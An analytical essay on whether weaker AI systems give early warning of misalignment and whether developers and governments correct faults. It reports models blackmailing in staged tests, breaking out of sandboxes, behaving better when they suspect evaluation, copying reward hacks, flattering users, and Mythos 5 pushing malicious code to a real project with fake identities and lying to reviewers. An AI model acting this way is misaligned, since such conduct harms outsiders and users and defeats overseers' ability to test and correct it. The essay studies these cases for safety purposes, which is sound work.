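Brooks could reasonably claim these models as his "grumpy" machines. They were weak by the standards of late 2026, their blackmail harmed no one, and Anthropic made it public. But anyone would notice a grumpy machine, whereas these models were polite assistants to millions of people. Researchers found the blackmail only because they invented a company to test for it. So even if weaker systems do show dangerous behavior first, people may have to look for it to get the early warning.

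### A bad habit that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues made another discovery by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. When they then asked the model selected questions on other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. They called this emergent misalignment, because training the model in one narrow bad habit had produced others it had not been trained in.

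*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on the same kind of flawed code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on examples in which an assistant gave its user flawed code without saying so, not on the flaws alone.

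This is a useful early warning, because a small team found a surprising fault in a cheap experiment and researchers at other laboratories could study it within weeks. In June 2025 a group at OpenAI reported that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour. The fault was also easy to notice, since the model's answers openly recommended enslaving humanity.

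In a variant of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions that included the phrase, but answered normally without it. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model as safe. The result shows that a weak model can have a broad fault that most tests would miss, even without any ability to plan or deceive. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates such hidden triggers, because the researchers planted this one.

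### From 39% to 3.1%

Finding faults in weaker systems would help little if people didn't fix them. Some of the best evidence that they do fix them comes from Anthropic's tests of models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, both newer models.

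Lack of skill can't easily explain the fall in misbehaviour. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and in a separate test it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. So the rate of misbehaviour fell by a factor of more than 12 while the ability to misbehave was probably rising, as Brooks would hope.

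Progress was less consistent between the two Mythos models. An outside tester found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not meant to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A company can therefore reduce one fault while another gets worse, so improvement on a single measure is a poor summary of a model's character.

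A violation rate of 3.1% is still a problem. If a company gave an agent 1,000 tasks that all offered the same opportunity to break the rules, it could expect about 31 violations. Real work presumably offers far fewer such opportunities than a sandbox with holes in it, but companies run their agents on a great many tasks.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to know how much of the improvement is real. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could appear harmless whenever it recognised a test and then behave differently in use. The agentic-misalignment study had already found suggestive evidence of this. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was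 being tested.

More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

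Testers need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being watched changes its behaviour, and the 96% figure doesn't measure that. The model may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or it may have behaved well regardless. A careful employee might also wonder whether a strange request was a security drill and handle it properly either way.

In the sandbox tests, Mythos 5 broke the rules 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 broke them 3.1% of the time. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never breaks the rules when it recognises a test, but otherwise breaks them as often as Mythos 5. To score 3.1%, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests. AISI's figure makes that conceivable, in which case the training would have lowered the score without changing how often the model breaks the rules when it takes a situation to be real.

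Anthropic's measurements make that extreme explanation less likely. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript of an automated behavioural audit for whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If awareness had prevented every violation in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and the old rate of 39% had applied in the rest, the overall rate would have been about 22%. On those assumptions, awareness would explain less than half of the fall, and better training could explain the remainder. This supports only moderate optimism, because the calculation applies a figure from the audit to the sandbox scenarios, and the tools may have missed some awareness.

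Anthropic could settle much of this by reporting how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which suggests that awareness accounted for part of its good record.

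XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagree on whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Brooks's argument depends on the first explanation being mostly right, since people can't learn much from a fault that disappears only during tests.

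### Cheating in company

Tests can also miss a fault because they examine models one at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

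Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The size of the effect varied between OpenAI's models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
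|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is by far the weakest of the three. The trait was therefore present in an older model, as Brooks would predict, but a developer who tested that model on its own would have seen little sign of it. Most early-warning evidence so far comes from tests of single models, so other traits that appear only in groups could also have gone unnoticed.

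The results on correction are more worrying than the cheating itself. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the record of these attempts also showed other agents how to cheat, and 34% of the agents that saw the cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

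Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With no warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second warning. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

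Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which suggests that developers can train models to resist this kind of influence. But Vaid notes that in another group's experiments, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and he planted the first cheat himself in most experiments, so his figures don't measure how often cheating would start or spread in a real company.

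### Do staged tests invite what they find?

If testers put a secret in a model's inbox, threaten the model with replacement and remove most of its other options, it is not surprising when the model uses the secret. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared research on AI scheming with experiments from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language. They argued that both fields had relied too much on striking anecdotes and had read human motives into behaviour without adequate controls. Language models have also learned from many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, so a model that does the same in a test may just be continuing a familiar kind of story.

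Anthropic accepted part of this criticism in the blackmail study itself, noting that the scenario placed the important facts unusually close together and might have made blackmail seem the expected next step. The objection rules out reading the 96% as a forecast, because no real office resembles the invented company closely enough for anyone to infer how often a deployed model would blackmail its manager.

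This objection is weaker against the claim that the models have a dangerous tendency at all. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far less often when it concluded that it was in a test. If it had merely been playing a part in an obvious fiction, it should have done so at least as often. Proper controls also answer much of Summerfield's complaint. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, so the label must have caused the difference in copying.

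Some models have misbehaved in tests that were not designed to provoke it. AISI's cybersecurity evaluations measure what models can do, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the leading models tried to cheat on them and rarely admitted it. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its detection program may have missed some cases.

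The most direct reply is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran simulated versions of an evaluation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people in July. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

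Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models believe they are in a simulation even when customers are using them. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think nothing is real. This is sensible, because a belief that excuses harm in a test could also excuse it in use. But good behaviour is less informative when a model suspects a test, so testers can't take it at face value.

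### From present models to much stronger ones

AI companies already rely on a version of Brooks's argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the company's experience with earlier models, and with models trained in deliberately adversarial ways, among its reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models. The report also acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

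Small steps can make it hard to decide when to worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks Anthropic was probably right that the latest model had not crossed its next threshold for biological danger. But he is not convinced that the company's tests would catch a sudden change in advance, when someone works out how to overcome the failures that now hold the models back. If he is right, a dangerous model could come directly after a long run of modest test results.

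How much warning people get depends on the difference between the ability a model needs to attempt something and the ability it needs to succeed. That difference is large for blackmail. The models of 2025 could write a threatening email, but they could not follow it up for long or stop their developers from retraining them. People therefore saw the attempts well before such attempts could do serious damage. The same is likely true of attempts by AI systems to copy themselves, steal money or take over a company's computers, provided that some models try these things before they are good at them.

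Misleading the testers is different, because the better a model is at it, the less evidence they see. Researchers can still catch present models suspecting a test, either because the models write down their suspicion or because tools can find it in their internal activity. Brooks could fairly count this as an early warning. But a much stronger model might recognise tests without leaving any sign that researchers could read, and a treacherous turn could then come without warning.

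Developers are also starting to depend on models for help with testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems that evaluated them. Nothing suggests that either model interfered with its results, but a misaligned successor doing the same work could damage the systems meant to reveal its faults.

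These experiments support the premise that weaker systems reveal the danger first, for current models and for faults that a model has no reason or ability to hide. They can't establish it for a system much better than its testers at telling a test from real work. Researchers can check whether a model behaves the same way after they suppress its awareness of being tested, and they can compare its behavior in the laboratory and at work. If the gap between laboratory and work behavior grew with each generation, good test results would become less informative even as scores improved.

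## Incidents in use, and what developers and governments changed after them

Brooks's correction premise is about what people do once they know a model has a fault. In three well-documented incidents since 2023, they stopped the immediate trouble within days but took much longer to deal with its cause.

### Bing's bad temper

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, whose personality became known as Sydney, to a limited group of users. Within days they were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, or insisted that the year was still 2022. On 16 February the New York Times published a long exchange in which the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

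Microsoft had found that long conversations confused the model. On 17 February the company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, and the outbursts largely stopped. By June it had improved the system enough to allow 30 questions per conversation.

This case fits Brooks's series of bad-tempered machines better than any other. The chatbot was weak and openly unpleasant, and Microsoft could change it overnight because it ran on the company's own computers. But Microsoft had missed an earlier warning in November 2022, when a user complained on its support forum about Sydney's rudeness during a trial in India. The problem also came back in a milder form in February 2024, when users found a prompt that made Copilot, the chatbot's successor, demand their worship. People had to provoke the behaviour deliberately by then, but Microsoft still had to add more filters.

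### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users soon posted examples, including one in which it praised someone for stopping their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

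OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about why testing failed. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. It had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

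Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and followed the users' verdict. It therefore mistook the flattery for an improvement, much as Wentworth had warned. OpenAI promised to test for flattery in future and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

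The model still tended to flatter users after OpenAI restored the old version. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem for the whole industry and had no easy fix. The Associated Press reported that two legal groups sued OpenAI in November 2025 on behalf of seven users, four of whom had died by suicide. The groups alleged that the company had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering. Their complaint covered the model in general, which people had been using since May 2024, and not only the few days of the faulty update.

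These are allegations, and it is hard to prove what caused a suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT told them. But when so many vulnerable people use one model, even a small fault in its answers could do a great deal of harm.

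OpenAI also found it difficult to withdraw the model. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it restored the model within 24 hours because many paying customers objected. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, though software developers could still build on it. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. The Decoder points out that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 had signed petitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users.

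OpenAI took about four days to undo the update and almost ten months to retire GPT-4o. Brooks expects people to notice what is wrong with a machine and want it changed, but some users petitioned to keep GPT-4o, and many liked the quality that others blamed for the harm.

### Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data inside a simulated network. It let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do.

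In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get into the target network by the permitted routes. It then concluded, without good evidence, that the network used software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a real project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used fake identities to press for approval. XenoSpectrum reports that when reviewers objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct the code, and tried to add the malicious part again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

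The model's unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the alarm came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the exercise itself. An agent that attracted less attention might have continued for longer.

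AISI also explained why the agents had internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The rule had suited those earlier models but was out of date by the time Mythos 5 arrived.

AISI has since stopped providing internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is sound engineering, and AISI made the changes within months of an incident that hurt nobody.

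Similar incidents had happened before. Two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An outside partner had told the models that they had no internet access, then connected them to it by mistake. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the search missed some records, which contained a fourth case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. If someone had read the transcript at the time, AISI could have had six months' warning that its rule on internet access was out of date.

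Anthropic then searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Three models that Anthropic released later did so far less often, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Part of the fall may again be because the models recognised that they were being tested.

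At OpenAI the rate rose instead, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The zero for GPT-5.5 isn't entirely reassuring, because when that model gave up on an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles and not the harm it would do. GPT-5.5 may have been willing to attack, and the later models may just have been better at it.

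Clear instructions did not reliably prevent the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the July incident in simulation and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, along with 16 other clarifications. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training methods to confirm it. AISI has repaired its own test environment, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the cause in the models is gone.

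### Why counting incidents is misleading

A rise or fall in the number of incidents doesn't by itself show whether correction is working, because the number of people using AI changes too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, added 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million, so the number of incidents per ChatGPT user fell by almost half.

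Neither calculation is very useful. The database covers everything from faked videos to driverless cars, so the number of ChatGPT users is the wrong denominator. It also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and journalists follow AI far more closely than they used to.

The databases also have no natural unit to count. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* counts all 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests as one incident, although two companies' models took them in ten separate runs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write summaries of news stories. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) groups eight lawsuits into one entry. It classes the matter as an incident because a news article linked the model to suicides, a much lower standard than a court would apply.

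Incident counts can also make honest companies look bad, because a competitor that never searches its records will have no incidents to disclose. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September along with a new system for reporting them.

Aviation's figures are more useful because airlines know how many flights they operate and can't easily hide a crash. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the number of violations per thousand opportunities, measured in the same way every year. AISI's tests come close, with Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but few customers use a model under such conditions. Anthropic's rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is far lower, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach anyone else's computer.

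### A delay of six weeks

Brooks also expects institutions to adapt before a disaster forces them to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

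This is a real sacrifice for a company in a fierce race. But in its December reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The effect is small partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped.

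The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and may be wrong. It also measures only the time gained, not how Anthropic uses it. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the company's models even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have otherwise. But if people need months or years to learn how to control the next generation of AI, one company acting alone has given them almost none of that time.

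A joint delay should achieve more, but companies that agree to one may break competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements may not be enough. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about any conversation about slowing development.

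Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough for companies to share test results, but an agreement to stop training is much closer to what competition law exists to prevent.

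### What the law requires

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, when a company knows least about what the model will do. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, by up to 16 months.

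The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the congressional sponsors of a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act cited the July findings as a reason for urgency. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which, according to The Next Web in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The government would need convincing evidence of danger before anything had gone badly wrong, and tests might not provide it if the model behaved well in them.

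American states can also use existing laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against OpenAI over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and they cite flattery, suicides and rogue agents. Lawsuits like these can make a company pay for harm that its customers didn't notice or didn't mind. But they are slow, and the states sued eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

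Britain's AISI is one of the world's most experienced AI testing bodies, but the country has no dedicated AI law, so the institute depends on companies' cooperation. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek such an agreement. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

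China's rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require many of them to pass a security assessment but focus on the content they produce. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported. The same month an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Chinese officials are evidently discussing loss of control, though they have not yet written the promised law.

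### Two readings of the record

Someone who agrees with Brooks can find much support in these incidents. Nobody has lost control of AI in the way pessimists fear, and Microsoft, OpenAI and AISI each stopped the immediate problem within days of noticing it. OpenAI and AISI then published accounts that embarrassed them, and other developers could learn from their mistakes without repeating them. Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders far less often in simulation, and the company delayed its next model without waiting for a disaster. Politicians in several countries now discuss a danger that few of them mentioned in 2017.

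A pessimist would reply that people corrected small, visible faults when the fixes were easy, such as limiting the length of conversations, restoring the previous week's model or disconnecting a test from the internet. Withdrawing a model that customers loved took much longer. When Anthropic made a larger sacrifice, it acted alone and gained perhaps three days. No government has yet passed a law that would make Anthropic's competitors wait too.

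The pessimist's account explains more of the record because it covers both the quick repairs and the slow ones. Boeing and the makers of leaded petrol also put off corrections that threatened their business. Still, companies and governments won't necessarily refuse every expensive correction. Regulators kept Boeing's 737 MAX fleet grounded for 20 months, and AI regulators could gain the same power before they need it.

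Much of the protection still depends on individuals paying attention. In July one reviewer refused to approve the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside a secure environment. AISI concluded that several of the attempts had failed narrowly, because someone was vigilant and not because a technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.
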